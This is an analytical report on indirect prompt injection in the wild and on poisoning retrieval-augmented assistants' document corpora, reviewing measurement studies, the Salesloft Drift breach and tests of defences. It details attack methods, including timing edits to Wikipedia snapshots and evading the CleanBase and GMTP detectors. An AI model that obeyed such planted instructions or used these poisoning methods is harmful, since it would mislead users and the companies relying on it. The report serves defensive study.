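Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) give a much fuller count in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion web addresses, for 3,963 phrases. Of the 27,860 matches, they confirmed 12,075 as instructions to an AI system. Many of the others came from tutorials, code examples and articles about prompt injection. The confirmed instructions were on 9,676 pages (about eight in every million) and 285 hosts (roughly one website in 87,000). Adding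 results from Censys and Shodan, two search services for internet-connected servers, brought the total to 15,387 instructions.

A single website can add a lot to such a count. An instruction for the AI to send users to a particular site appeared 1,262 times, all on the same host. Across the whole collection, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the instructions.

Site operators wrote 81% of the instructions in the Common Crawl sample. Comments and other user posts contained only 220, and material that third parties had placed on a platform, such as job advertisements, contained 2,124. These two groups are the closest to a guest's edits on a shared drive or a customer's support ticket, because the writer doesn't own the place where the text appears. More than half of the operators' instructions were in HTTP headers, which are fields that a web server sends along with a page. A connector that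 indexes only the text of documents would probably never copy them.

Two security companies have published smaller collections. *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), from Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, describes 12 cases from the company's monitoring data. *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, by Forcepoint researcher Mayur Sewani, describes ten live websites that his team found by searching for four phrases. Neither company says how many pages it examined, so their cases can't be used to estimate how common planted instructions are. At least one website appears in both collections, so the counts can't simply be added together.

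| Report | What it searched | What it found | Evidence that instructions worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Common Crawl snapshots | 32% rise in malicious cases, no totals | None reported |
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion web addresses, plus Censys and Shodan | 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages | Up to 8% compliance in the researchers' own trials |
| Unit 42 | Its own monitoring data | 12 cases described | No confirmed success against deployed ad checkers |
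| Sewani | Public websites | Ten websites | None reported |

### What counted as malicious

Google's malicious category covers attempts to steal data or destroy files. Google classes instructions to recommend one business over others separately, as search engine optimisation, so the 32% rise excludes them. An instruction to favour a particular supplier could be a serious problem for a company assistant, but Google's figure doesn't show whether such instructions are becoming more common.

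Khodayari and colleagues found only 13 attempts to steal data among the 15,387 instructions, compared with 1,521 attempts to promote a product, source or person. The largest group, 8,894 instructions, was meant to disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce useless text such as random numbers. Thousands more were defensive, written to protect personal information or copyrighted work, or to find out whether a visitor was a bot. An instruction could belong to more than one group.

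Some of the people behind Sewani's ten websites may have had harmless motives, though he calls them all attackers. One site tells the AI that the copyright owner forbids it to answer and suggests that it write a poem about corn instead. Khodayari and colleagues would probably classify this as data protection. Another site tells the AI not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking contest. That page may be a puzzle whose creator didn't want contestants to solve it with AI.

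Unit 42 rates severity by what the writer asked for, because it had little information about which methods worked. An order to delete a database therefore counts as critical even if no AI system that reads the page has access to a database. Data destruction made up 14.2% of the intents that Unit 42 recorded, second to irrelevant output, which made up 28.6%.

All four searches looked for instructions, so they would miss nearly all planted falsehoods. Phrase searches also flag harmless text. For example, Unit 42's article begins with a warning to AI agents not to follow the commands it quotes, and a simple search might well count that warning as a planted instruction.

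### Whether any instruction worked

The clearest attempt at fraud was a scam advertisement that Unit 42 reported in December 2025. The page contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement, most of them hidden from human readers. Unit 42 calls this the first known real-world case of its kind but knows of no confirmed success against an ad-checking system in use.

Sewani writes that in every case the AI reads the page and "a real-world action executes". He shows that the instructions were online and describes them in detail, including one to send $5,000 through PayPal, but he doesn't identify an AI system that obeyed any of them or a person who lost money.

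Khodayari and colleagues tested this by having 13 models summarise web pages that contained such instructions. In 5,200 trials, compliance reached 8% for smaller models when the page was converted to plain text. It fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure. This is a concern for retrieval systems because many parsers convert documents to plain text before chunking them. The 8% figure may understate what a determined attacker could achieve, because most of the instructions were crude, whereas the laboratory attacks with success rates above 80% used text that researchers had designed for the purpose.

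Neither Google nor Forcepoint found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns behind these instructions, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Sewani suspects organised tooling because the same templates appear on several sites. Khodayari and colleagues measured heavy reuse, which fits this explanation but would also occur if website owners copied a well-known joke from one another.

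Attackers may also be using channels that these searches don't cover. Sublime Security, which sells email protection, describes a fake cloud-storage renewal email with hidden text meant to convince AI filters that the message was harmless. A mailbox connector could index an email like this, but a search of public web pages wouldn't find it.

For the same reason, a company can't use the web counts to estimate how many poisoned documents to expect in its own corpus. At eight pages per million, the manufacturer's 4,000-document vendor export would contain about 0.03 pages with planted instructions. But the export is not a random sample of the web, and someone who wanted to mislead that company's technicians would put the text in that export.

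### The Salesloft Drift breach

In the 2025 breach at Salesloft, a sales software company, an attacker broke into the supplier of an integration. Salesloft's Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites and connect to other services, such as the customer database Salesforce. For these connections, Drift held OAuth tokens, which let one program use another without a password.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* reports that an intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, between March and June 2025. The intruder then entered Drift's cloud environment and took its customers' tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attacker used the tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce systems and search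 it for passwords and access keys. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The stolen tokens already gave access, so the attacker didn't have to break into each organisation separately.

The published reports describe attackers reading and copying customer data, but none mentions altered customer records. They do describe other changes. The intruder added a guest user and set up automated workflows in Salesloft's GitHub account. The attacker deleted the records of some queries in customers' Salesforce systems to hide the theft.

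Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, published a detailed timeline. The attacker logged in on 12 August, spent several days learning how the support system worked, and exported the text of the company's support cases on 17 August in just over three minutes. The timeline lists no edits to those cases, but Cloudflare does not state that there were none.

The attacker could have poisoned the records only if the tokens gave write access. A chat agent that passes visitors' enquiries to Salesforce probably needs permission to create records, and may also be allowed to edit them. If it can edit them, anyone who steals its tokens could put false text into hundreds of companies' support records. Microsoft's Salesforce connector, on its default schedule, could add that text to a company's index within 15 minutes.

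Changing one sentence in a support case would be a much smaller event than the theft, so it might also be harder to notice. Cloudflare learned of the breach on 23 August, 11 days after the first login, and only because Salesforce and Salesloft told it. Its investigators reconstructed the export from the remaining logs, although the attacker had deleted the export job. Cloudflare warns that logs of traffic between outside services can be hard to capture.

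Stolen data can also help an attacker poison a retrieval system later. Support cases contain customers' questions in their own words, which an attacker could use to write a passage that those questions will retrieve. No published account suggests that the attacker did this, but Cloudflare expected the stolen information to lead to further attacks on customers.

### Edits timed to a snapshot

Someone who can edit a source only briefly might still get false text copied if they know when the copy will be made. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues studied this for Wikipedia, which many developers use as training data, in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). Volunteers remove much of Wikipedia's vandalism within minutes. But developers download periodic snapshots, and a snapshot keeps any false edit that was on the page when it was copied, even if a volunteer soon removes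 it from the live page.

Wikipedia took its English snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month. The software worked through the articles in a fixed order at a nearly constant speed, so an attacker could estimate the copying time for an article as

t ≈ t₀ + (t_prev − t₀,prev),

where t₀ is the start of the new snapshot, t₀,prev the start of the previous one, and t_prev the time at which the software copied the article in the previous one. If the previous snapshot reached the article 9 hours and 40 minutes after it began, and the new one begins at 02:00, the attacker would expect the software to copy the article at about 11:40.

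These predictions were usually accurate to within about 30 minutes, but the researchers could determine the true copying times only to within roughly another 30 minutes. They therefore assumed an attacker could place an edit within an hour of the copy. About 32% of reversions took longer than an hour.

An edit can still fail if it comes after the copy is made or if a volunteer removes it before then. Allowing for both, the researchers estimated that an attacker could poison at least 6.5% of articles. They based this on Wikipedia's edit history and made no false edits. They note that limits on editing and bans on suspicious accounts would probably lower the figure, while repeated attempts on the same article would raise the attacker's chances.

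The 6.5% figure is about training data and does not apply to company documents, but the timing problem also affects scheduled imports. Suppose the manufacturer's connector copies the shared drive at 02:00 every night. A guest changes a pressure limit at 01:50 and restores the correct value at 02:30. The file is wrong for only 40 minutes, but the assistant can use the false limit until the next night's sync, about 5,000 questions later. An engineer who checks the file in the morning will find the correct value.

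The next sync normally corrects the index, whereas a Wikipedia snapshot stays wrong permanently. A quarterly vendor export is closer to the snapshot, because a false edit in the export can remain in the corpus until the next one arrives. The guest would also have to know when the sync runs. Someone who can use the assistant could find out by changing a harmless detail and asking about it until the answer changes. But in many company folders, nobody checks edits as quickly as Wikipedia's volunteers do, so an attacker may not need to time the edit.

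Carlini and colleagues recommend copying pages in a random order, or waiting before including new edits so that moderators have time to remove bad ones. Event-driven syncs have no fixed schedule, but they copy a false edit almost immediately. They should also copy the correction soon after somebody makes it, unless requests are queued.

### Documentation feeds and company corpora

Many coding assistants read software documentation that another organisation maintains, and an attacker who could edit it might reach every developer whose assistant uses it. None of the reports above traces a planted instruction through such a feed. The nearest examples are on ordinary web pages. Sewani found that the visible text of one site included a command to delete files, and warns that a coding tool could read it while researching a task. Khodayari and colleagues counted 157 attempts across 24 hosts to make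 an AI system run commands. These cases show that people publish such text, but not that a coding assistant has obeyed it. The evidence that poisoned documentation can mislead these assistants comes from laboratory experiments.

These reports also contain no confirmed case of anyone maliciously poisoning a company's corpus through a connector or vendor export. The web searches covered public pages and the Drift investigators were looking for stolen data, so neither was likely to find an attack such as a poisoned page in a private wiki.

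A successful attack might never become public. Somebody has to ask the triggering question, perhaps months after the attacker planted the text, and notice that the answer is wrong. The company then has to trace the answer to a particular passage, establish that the error was deliberate, and decide to publish what it found. If noticing, tracing, establishing intent and publishing each happened 30% of the time once the previous step had happened, about 0.8% of successful attacks (0.3⁴) would become public. There would then be a 44% chance that 100 successful attacks produced no public report. The 30% is invented, but the true rates could easily be lower for a planted falsehood, because it looks just like an honest mistake.

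Tracing a false answer to its source is especially difficult when the company logs only the question and the answer, because those logs don't record which chunk the model used. If the connector has since replaced that chunk with a corrected version, the false text may be gone from the index too.

Carlini and colleagues looked for past use of another attack, in which someone buys an expired web domain and replaces the images that a training dataset links to. For one dataset, they were able to compare the current images with the originals. Only one domain fitted the pattern, and its new owner was just showing advertisements. A company could make a similar comparison if it kept old versions of its chunks. If every sync overwrites them, the company can find no poisoned documents in its current index and still know little about what its assistant retrieved the month before.

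## Tests of scanning, re-scanning and tracing

A company can scan documents for signs of poisoning as they arrive, scan them again later, and trace a wrong answer to its source after somebody reports it. Researchers have tested scanning and tracing methods on public question collections, often with good results. But poisoned documents are so rare in most imports that even an accurate scanner's alarms are mostly false, and a document that passes one scan may fail another months later.

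### What a scanner can look for

The most obvious sign of a planted document is text that reads like an instruction to a model. In *CleanBase*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested two detectors that look for such text, PromptGuard from Meta and DataSentinel from an academic team. When the planted documents contained explicit instructions, PromptGuard found nearly all of them, but it also flagged 27.9% of genuine documents. DataSentinel flagged only 0.4% of genuine documents but missed 19% to 70% of the planted ones, depending on how the attacker phrased the instruction.

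Both did worse on PoisonedRAG, whose texts mostly state a false answer and its supporting details. PromptGuard missed 36% of the texts from the standard version of that attack, and DataSentinel missed 98%. A manufacturer's corpus may cause more false alarms than these test collections, because manuals are full of instructions for technicians, such as "disconnect the power before opening the housing", which a scanner could mistake for an attack.

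Another sign is hidden text, which a scanner can flag by comparing the words a reader sees on the page with the words the parser extracts. The scanner needs the original file for this, because the parser's plain-text output doesn't show which words were hidden. Many legitimate files contain text that doesn't appear on the page, such as speaker notes and image descriptions, so a difference alone is weak evidence of poisoning. The check also misses malicious text that is visible on the page.

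A scanner can also look for unnatural wording. Some attacks add strings of odd words to make a passage match a question, which raises the passage's perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the text. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that a perplexity filter removed at least 99.6% of the retrieved PoisonedRAG texts. The same filter removed between 2% and 87% of the retrieved texts from AdvDecoding, an attack that uses a language model to write more fluent text.

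The threshold can change these results completely. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, also tested perplexity on PoisonedRAG, setting thresholds from 1,000 texts sampled from each collection. On Natural Questions, it missed every poisoned text even when the threshold was low enough to flag the 10% of the sample with the highest perplexity. The two teams measured perplexity with different language models and built their attack texts differently, which probably explains part of the gap.

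The fourth sign is unusual similarity among documents. When an attacker plants five texts for the same question, the texts tend to resemble each other more closely than ordinary documents do. *CleanBase* relies on this sign.

| Sign | What the scanner needs | What it tends to miss | Likely false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-like text | The text | Planted falsehoods | Manuals and procedures |
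| Hidden text | The original file and the parser's output | Visible text | Speaker notes, image descriptions |
| Unnatural wording | The text and a language model | Fluent text | Part numbers, codes, tables |
| Unusual similarity | The rest of the corpus | One or two planted documents | Successive editions, shared templates |

### CleanBase and similarity among documents

CleanBase begins by computing an embedding for every document and linking each one to its ten nearest neighbours by cosine similarity. This produces far too many links, so the method then keeps only those whose similarity exceeds

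τ = μ + zσ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the similarities in a random half of the links, and z is 2.5 by default. Finally it looks for cliques, groups of at least three documents that are all linked to each other, and flags every document in them. The middle step is essential. When Jin and colleagues left it out, the method flagged more than 99% of genuine documents.

CleanBase was tested on six collections of 5,183 to 5.4 million documents, including Natural Questions, HotpotQA, financial questions and scientific claims. Five of the nine attacks used plain planted instructions, and for those the average miss rate was at most 2%. For the attacks designed for retrieval systems, the average miss rate was zero for GASLITEing, 5.7% for the standard version of PoisonedRAG, 16.5% for Phantom, and 34.2% for the version of PoisonedRAG in which the attacker knows the retriever.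 On Natural Questions, CleanBase missed 73% of the texts from that last attack.

Removing the flagged documents cut the standard PoisonedRAG attack's success rate on HotpotQA from 97% of the targeted questions to 6%.

CleanBase's false-alarm rate averaged 1.9%. On Natural Questions it was 1.8%, but the collection is so large that this amounts to about 48,000 genuine documents. If the attacker planted 500 texts, as in the paper's opening test, CleanBase would catch about 452 of them, and fewer than 1 in 100 flagged documents would be poisoned.

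Jin and colleagues argue that removing these genuine documents does little harm, because other documents contain the same knowledge. Results on their ordinary test questions support this, as the share for which the system found at least one relevant document fell only from 66.0% to 65.7%. They also wrote questions about documents that at least one detector had wrongly flagged. For those questions, the average share of relevant documents retrieved fell from 93.8% to 85.0%. This drop probably understates the harm from removing genuine documents, because PromptGuard produced far more false alarms than CleanBase, so most of the sampled documents may have been ones that CleanBase kept.

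Wikipedia contains more repetition than a company's technical files do. The torque value for a discontinued valve might appear in only one document. But a company may also have three editions of the same manual, or one template filled in for three sizes of pump, and these could easily form a clique. No experiment in the paper covers a corpus like this, so an operator should measure the false-alarm rate on its own documents before letting the method delete anything.

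The method's miss rate also depends on the embedding model. For PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, it was 9.6% with one version of Contriever, 41.6% with another version and 92.6% with a model called ANCE.

### Attackers who know about CleanBase

Jin and colleagues then tested an attacker who knew how CleanBase worked but not its settings. The attacker used a language model to reword the five texts to make them differ. CleanBase missed 20% of these texts on average, and the attack succeeded for 20% of the questions, compared with 47% without a defence.

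A better-informed attacker also knew the embedding models, and optimised the texts to match the question while differing from each other. CleanBase missed 96% of these texts and barely reduced the attack's success rate, from 38.7% of the questions to 37.3%. The paper describes the results as evidence of robustness because making texts less similar also makes them less effective. The original attack did succeed more often, for 48.8% of the questions, but this offers a company little reassurance. The test used a public embedding model, and a company that uses a public model has to assume that attackers can use it too.

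The simplest way around CleanBase is to plant no more than two documents per question, because two documents can't form a clique of three. For PoisonedRAG on the financial collection, going from five texts to two reduced the success rate from 42% to 29%. Attackers may be able to avoid even this drop, because the *DenialRAG* passages often work with a single document per question, and CleanBase could not detect a lone passage.

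### GMTP and unnatural wording

GMTP (gradient-based masked token probability) looks for unnatural wording, as a perplexity filter does, but checks only the words that made the document match the question. It runs after retrieval and before the language model processes the documents.

For each retrieved document, the method calculates how strongly each token affects the similarity score, using the length of the gradient

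g_t = ‖∇_{e_t} Sim(q, d)‖,

where e_t is the embedding of token t, q is the question and d the document. It picks up to ten tokens with the largest values, hides them one at a time, and has BERT, a small language model, predict each hidden token from the surrounding text. The average probability for the five hardest tokens is the document's score. A normal sentence gives BERT plenty of clues, but a string of words chosen only to match a question gives it almost none.

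The method removes a document if its score falls below a tenth of the average for documents known to be genuine. On Natural Questions with the DPR retriever, that average was 0.225, so the cutoff was about 0.023. Poisoned documents from PoisonedRAG averaged about 0.0002.

Kim and colleagues tested GMTP on 200 questions from each of Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, with two retrievers and three attacks. GMTP removed 96.7–100% of the poisoned documents that the system had retrieved, including those from AdvDecoding. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 70–90% to 4–10%.

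The false-alarm rate was between 2.3% and 5.1%. False alarms can affect users more than this rate suggests, because each one removes a document that the retriever had just chosen as a good match. On MS MARCO with Contriever, the share of correct answers with no attack fell from 71% to 59.5%. In technical documents, the words that match a question are often part numbers or error codes, which BERT would have trouble predicting. Setting the threshold from the company's own documents should help, but the paper doesn't test technical documents.

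An attacker can weaken the signal by using fewer odd tokens, but the system then retrieves fewer of the planted texts. With only one optimised token per document, GMTP removed between 50% and 70% of the retrieved PoisonedRAG texts, compared with 96% or more with five. On Natural Questions, the system retrieved 282 of the 1,000 planted texts in the one-token version and 773 in the full version.

The paper's main limitation is that it doesn't test false statements written in ordinary prose. Kim and colleagues suggest that such text is hard to detect but that its author can't be sure the system will retrieve it. That reassurance looks weak because Sung and colleagues found that including a question's wording was enough to get planted text retrieved, and ordinary prose can easily repeat a question.

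GMTP also can't run at import in its published form, because it needs a question to calculate the gradients. A company could test new chunks against a list of expected questions. The company would also need a retriever that exposes its gradients, but a hosted embedding service normally returns only the embedding.

### What a reviewer sees in the flagged pile

The manufacturer's vendor export contains 20,000 chunks, five of them poisoned. Suppose its scanner detects 90% of poisoned chunks and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones. It will flag 4.5 poisoned chunks on average and about 200 genuine ones. The share of flagged chunks that are poisoned is

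πd / (πd + (1 − π)f) = 4.5 / (4.5 + 200) ≈ 2.2%,

where π is the poisoned share of the import (0.00025), d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. About 1 flagged chunk in 45 is poisoned, even though the scanner is "90% accurate" on poison and "99% accurate" on everything else. For half of the flagged chunks to be poisoned, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 4,400.

The detectors that Jin and colleagues tested are further from that target than the invented detector. The table applies the tested detectors' average rates to the export, assuming that all five chunks come from the standard PoisonedRAG attack and are aimed at the same question.

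| Detector | Poisoned chunks found, out of 5 | False alarms | Poisoned share of flagged chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scanner | 4.5 | 200 | 2.2% |
| CleanBase | 4.7 | 380 | 1.2% |
| DataSentinel | 0.1 | 80 | 0.1% |
| PromptGuard | 3.2 | 5,579 | 0.06% |

These rates may be optimistic for a real deployment. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 118 studies of RAG defences. The studies reported an improvement in 92% of cases, but nearly all of the researchers had tested their own defence, and only one study met the reviewers' standard for independence. The reviewers had serious concerns about missing confidence intervals or other measures of uncertainty in 72 studies. The most common test collections were Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, so much of the evidence about these methods comes from the same Wikipedia and web passages.

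A human reviewer could read the 205 chunks the invented scanner flags in about ten hours, at three minutes each. That is practical once a quarter and much more productive than reading 205 random chunks, which would contain 0.05 poisoned ones on average. Recognising the poison is harder. A planted pressure limit looks like any other, so the reviewer has to check it against an approved specification. Somebody who has just dismissed 44 harmless chunks may not check the next one carefully. If the reviewer recognises only half of the poisoned chunks they see, the company finds two of the five.

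The scanner will also miss some. If it detects each chunk independently, the chance that it flags all five is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

Deleting flagged chunks automatically would avoid the review but remove about 200 genuine chunks every quarter. Some of those might have been outranking a poisoned chunk and keeping it out of the top five. If the scanner deleted the correct pressure table and missed the false one, the company would be worse off than with no scanner.

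A second, different check can reduce the number of flagged chunks. If it had the same accuracy and its errors were unrelated to the first scanner's, about four poisoned chunks and two genuine ones would fail both. In practice the errors are likely to overlap, because several detectors may flag the same genuine text, such as a table of part numbers. Knowing more about the source also helps. Suppose the company learns that an intruder used one vendor account, which wrote 400 of the chunks, including all five poisoned ones. Scanning only those 400 would flag, on average, 4.5 poisoned chunks and about four genuine ones, so more than half of the flagged chunks would be poisoned.

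### When to scan again

A re-scan is useful when the detector, its settings or the text has changed. Otherwise, it will usually give the same result.

The result of a similarity check depends on which other documents are in the corpus. If a vendor export contains two planted texts and a guest adds a third to the shared drive in March, a scan of the export in January could not have found the clique of three similar texts. Even if all three were in the export, a scan of only part of it could miss the clique. A similarity check therefore has to run across the whole corpus after loading, and again when enough new material has arrived.

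Text checks depend on a document's wording, so a scan is out of date as soon as a sync brings in an edit. They also depend on how the document is parsed and split into chunks. A parser upgrade might start extracting comments or hidden layers that the old version ignored, and new chunk boundaries could put a question and a false answer in the same chunk when they used to be in separate ones.

A new embedding model changes which documents count as neighbours, and it also greatly changes CleanBase's miss rate, as the ANCE results show. It changes which questions retrieve a planted chunk, so text that was harmless under the old model may become a problem without being edited.

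Detectors also improve. DataSentinel missed nearly all the PoisonedRAG texts in the test by Jin and colleagues, so a company that had scanned with it and later adopted a better method would have good reason to re-scan its documents, starting with the oldest.

| Event | What may have changed | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A bulk import or new connector finishes loading | Neighbouring documents | Similarity across the whole corpus |
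| Somebody edits a source document | The text | The changed chunks |
| The company changes its parser or chunking | The extracted text | All files in the affected formats |
| The company changes its embedding model | Neighbours and triggering questions | Similarity and question replay |
| The company adopts a better detector | What the scan can find | The whole corpus, including old documents |
| Somebody deletes or archives a genuine document | The score a planted chunk needs | Question replay |
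| An account is compromised, or a wrong answer leads to a planted text | How likely poison is in that source | Everything from the same source |

A full re-scan of the manufacturer's 200,000 chunks would produce about 2,000 alarms at a 1% false-alarm rate. The company can avoid reviewing the same ones every time by storing a checksum of each chunk that a reviewer has cleared, along with the detector's version. An alarm then needs review only if the text or the reason for the alarm is new. Similarity alarms are an exception, because a chunk can stay the same while its neighbours change.

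Some changes build up too slowly to trigger a re-scan. The shared drive may gain ten documents a night, none of which justifies scanning the whole corpus. A scheduled re-scan, perhaps once a quarter, would catch these changes, as long as somebody is responsible for running it.

### Replaying high-stakes questions

Scanners examine documents without regard to which questions matter. A company can also start from the questions, listing those where a wrong answer would do the most harm and checking what the assistant retrieves for them. For the manufacturer, these might concern pressure limits, electrical isolation and warranty conditions.

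Before an import, the company runs the list of questions and stores the chunks that each one retrieves, with their rank, score and checksum. It then loads the import into a staging copy of the index and runs the list again. If a chunk is new to the results, or its text has changed under the same title, a reviewer sees it next to the chunk it displaced. The reviewer can then see "16 bar" where the old passage had "10 bar", which is much easier to judge than an alarm about a passage shown on its own.

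With 300 questions and five chunks per question, the reviewer has 1,500 results to compare. If the import changes a tenth of them, the reviewer has 150 passages to read, fewer than the scanner's 205. The assistant would use each of those 150 passages for a question that matters. A random acceptance test would almost always miss a rarely triggered chunk, but the replay will find it whenever one of its triggering questions is on the list.

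Comparing chunks is better than comparing answers, because a model's wording varies between runs and it may give the right answer in the test despite having read the false passage. Storing the top 20 results instead of the top five would also show planted chunks just below the cutoff, which could enter the results when a competing document disappears. The company should run the list from an account with a customer's permissions as well as from an administrator's.

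The replay tests only the listed questions as they are worded, so each question needs a few variants. It will miss a planted passage about a topic not on the list. Genuine updates will cause most of the changes in results, as they cause most scanner alarms, and a vendor that reformats its whole manual could change nearly every result at once.

*AI-Assisted Knowledge Access for Legacy Enterprise Asset Management in Energy Operations* (Mercier, de Costa and colleagues, 2026) describes how Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian energy company, tests document updates for an assistant that answers questions about its asset-management software. The company loads updated documents into a staging area, tests them against a fixed set of prompts, and promotes them only if they pass. It also checks for duplicates, missing metadata, chunks of unusual length and inconsistent handling of acronyms. The assistant's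 logs record retrieval scores and citations, which help staff notice when an update has made results worse.

Mercier and colleagues report that staging reduced problems from document updates but give no figure. They designed these checks for quality, and a fluent false passage with complete metadata might pass them all. Still, a company with this process already has the staging copy, prompts and logs needed for a security replay. It would mainly have to add questions that an attacker might target and have someone compare the retrieved text with the previous version.

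### Tracing a wrong answer with RAGForensics

RAGForensics, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, starts from a question and the wrong answer that a user reported. They state the goal as finding a set of texts D_p whose removal from the corpus D minimises

(1/|Q|) Σ 1[LLM(R(q_i, K, D ∖ D_p), q_i) matches t_i],

where Q is the set of reported questions, t_i is the wrong answer to question q_i, and R retrieves the top K texts. In words, they want to remove the texts that make the system repeat its reported mistakes.

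Checking every text in the corpus would take too long, so the method uses the retriever to narrow the search:

1. It retrieves the top K texts for the reported question, with K set to five in the tests.
2. A language model reads each text separately and judges whether it pushes the reader towards the reported answer, ignoring whether that answer is true.
3. The method removes the texts that do and retrieves again, so that lower-ranked texts move up.
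4. It stops once it has found K texts that don't support the reported answer.

The third step finds planted texts that ranked below the top five. If an attacker planted 12 texts for one question, the first retrieval might return only five of them, and if those were deleted, the next retrieval would return five more.

The researchers tested RAGForensics on three attacks and three question collections, with 50 wrong answers for each combination. It classified 97.4% to 99.6% of texts correctly, missed at most 3.2% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the genuine ones. The results hardly changed when the researchers planted up to 40 texts per question. A simpler approach, in which the assistant's own model lists the passages it used, classified 83% to 100% of texts correctly.

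RAGForensics was also tested against planted texts written to fool its judging model. In one test, each text included a claim that it would lead to the correct answer, and in another, each contained the correct answer as well as the false one. RAGForensics still missed no more than 4.7% of the poisoned texts. It did better against informed attackers than CleanBase or GMTP, perhaps because the judge checks whether a text supports the wrong answer, which a planted text must do to be useful to the attacker.

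Tracing also benefits from a higher base rate of poisoned texts. If a reported question retrieves five poisoned texts and five genuine ones, a 2.7% false-alarm rate produces an average of 0.14 false alarms, compared with 540 at import.

All of this depends on a user noticing the wrong answer and reporting it. In the running example, the system retrieves the planted chunk about once every two days. If every retrieval produced a wrong answer and users reported one wrong answer in 20, the first report would arrive after about 40 days on average. A technician who believes the false pressure limit has no reason to report it. The test did not cover this stage, because the researchers selected 50 answers they already knew to be the attacker's.

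The method also can't distinguish an attack from an honest mistake. Zhang and colleagues suggest asking the question again after removing the flagged texts. If the same wrong answer comes back, they conclude that no attack caused it and that the model probably learned the error in training. But if an out-of-date manual caused the wrong answer, removing it would also change the answer, and the method would label the manual as poisoned.

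A dishonest user could cause RAGForensics to flag genuine documents. The judge does not check whether the reported answer is true, so if someone reported a correct pressure limit as wrong, RAGForensics would flag the documents that state it. A person should therefore confirm that the answer is wrong before the software removes anything.

RAGForensics works only for attacks that aim at a particular wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues say it can't trace texts that cause random errors, because those errors give too little information about their source. The trace also has to run on the corpus as it was when the user asked the question, and with that user's permissions. Otherwise it may find nothing wrong.

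## Tests of provenance checks, quarantine and removal

Besides scanning a document's text for poison, a company can check where the document came from, hold new documents until somebody approves them, and remove bad documents already in the corpus. Researchers have tested these three methods on small collections. They work well when the company already knows which accounts or documents to distrust, but they offer little protection against a false document that comes from a trusted source and passes inspection.

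### What a signature or checksum proves

A checksum is a short string that software computes from a file's contents. Changing even one character of the file changes the string. If a company keeps a list of approved documents' checksums, its indexing software can compare each incoming file's checksum with the list. A match shows that the file is identical to an approved document.

A digital signature adds the identity of the publisher. Patil (2026), in *RAGShield*, a proposed defence for government assistants, defines it as

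σ = Sign(k, h ‖ s ‖ t),

where h is the document's checksum, s the name of the source, t the time, and k a secret key that only the publisher should have. The symbol ‖ means that the software joins the three items together before signing them. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of k signed this exact document.

Neither method shows that the document is true. Suppose the component vendor signs its quarterly export to the manufacturer. If somebody alters a manual on the way, the signature won't match and the import will fail. But if the five poisoned chunks were in the vendor's manuals before the vendor signed them, the signature will be valid and the import will go ahead.

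Checksums are also hard to use on folders that people edit every day. A file on the shared drive stops matching its listed checksum whether a guest changes a pressure limit or an engineer corrects a typo. The company then has to review every edit or update the list automatically, and automatic updates would approve the guest's change too.

Signatures can cover embeddings as well as documents. *VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) proposes VectorPin, which signs each embedding together with a checksum of its source text and the name of the embedding model. Software reading the index can then detect later changes to any of the three. Without such a check, an intruder in the database could alter an embedding to change which questions retrieve a chunk, while leaving its text the same. Wanger surveyed seven products for storing embeddings and found no built-in check of this kind, though operators can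 add their own. VectorPin doesn't help if the attacker has the signing key, or if a chunk is already poisoned when the system first indexes and signs it.

### An insider with a valid key

Patil argues formally that provenance checks alone do nothing against a dishonest insider. If the system admits every document with a valid signature, an attacker with a valid signing key succeeds as often as if there were no defence. This result is deduced rather than measured, but it's hard to dispute.

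An experiment in an earlier version of the paper agrees with it. The test used 500 Wikipedia passages and a stand-in for real signatures. The provenance check blocked every unsigned or forged document. Attacks by insiders succeeded for 8% of questions, and for 11% when the insider also knew how the defence worked, the same rates as with no defence.

The earlier version also claims a limit on what outsiders can achieve when only a share p of the corpus has valid signatures:

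success with the check ≤ (1 − p) × success without it.

Treating the danger as proportional to the unsigned share of the corpus is reasonable when every document is signed (p = 1), because an outsider can't get anything in. It may be misleading at lower values of p, because an attacker needs only a few texts to affect the answer to one question. If a company signs 95% of its documents but still accepts unsigned ones, an outsider can plant a passage among the other 5% and may succeed on the targeted question about as often as if no documents were signed.

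Because of the insider problem, the current version of RAGShield adds a check on content. It extracts each number from a document, along with what the number refers to, and compares it with the values other sources give for the same thing. If at least two sources give a value and none matches the new document's number, the system treats that number as suspicious.

Patil tested this on 2,742 passages from five publications of the US tax authority, the IRS. The test used 430 altered passages, each with a dollar amount changed, sometimes by only $1. RAGShield caught all of them. A simpler defence that compared embeddings caught 79, because changing a number barely affects the embedding. In a sample of 100 pairs, the original and altered passages had an average cosine similarity of 0.9996.

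The perfect score applies only to numbers that appear in at least two places, which was true of 86 of the 199 distinct values in the collection. A torque value that appears in a single manual has nothing to be compared with. The test for false alarms was also too easy, because its 100 Wikipedia passages contained none of the government figures the software looks for.

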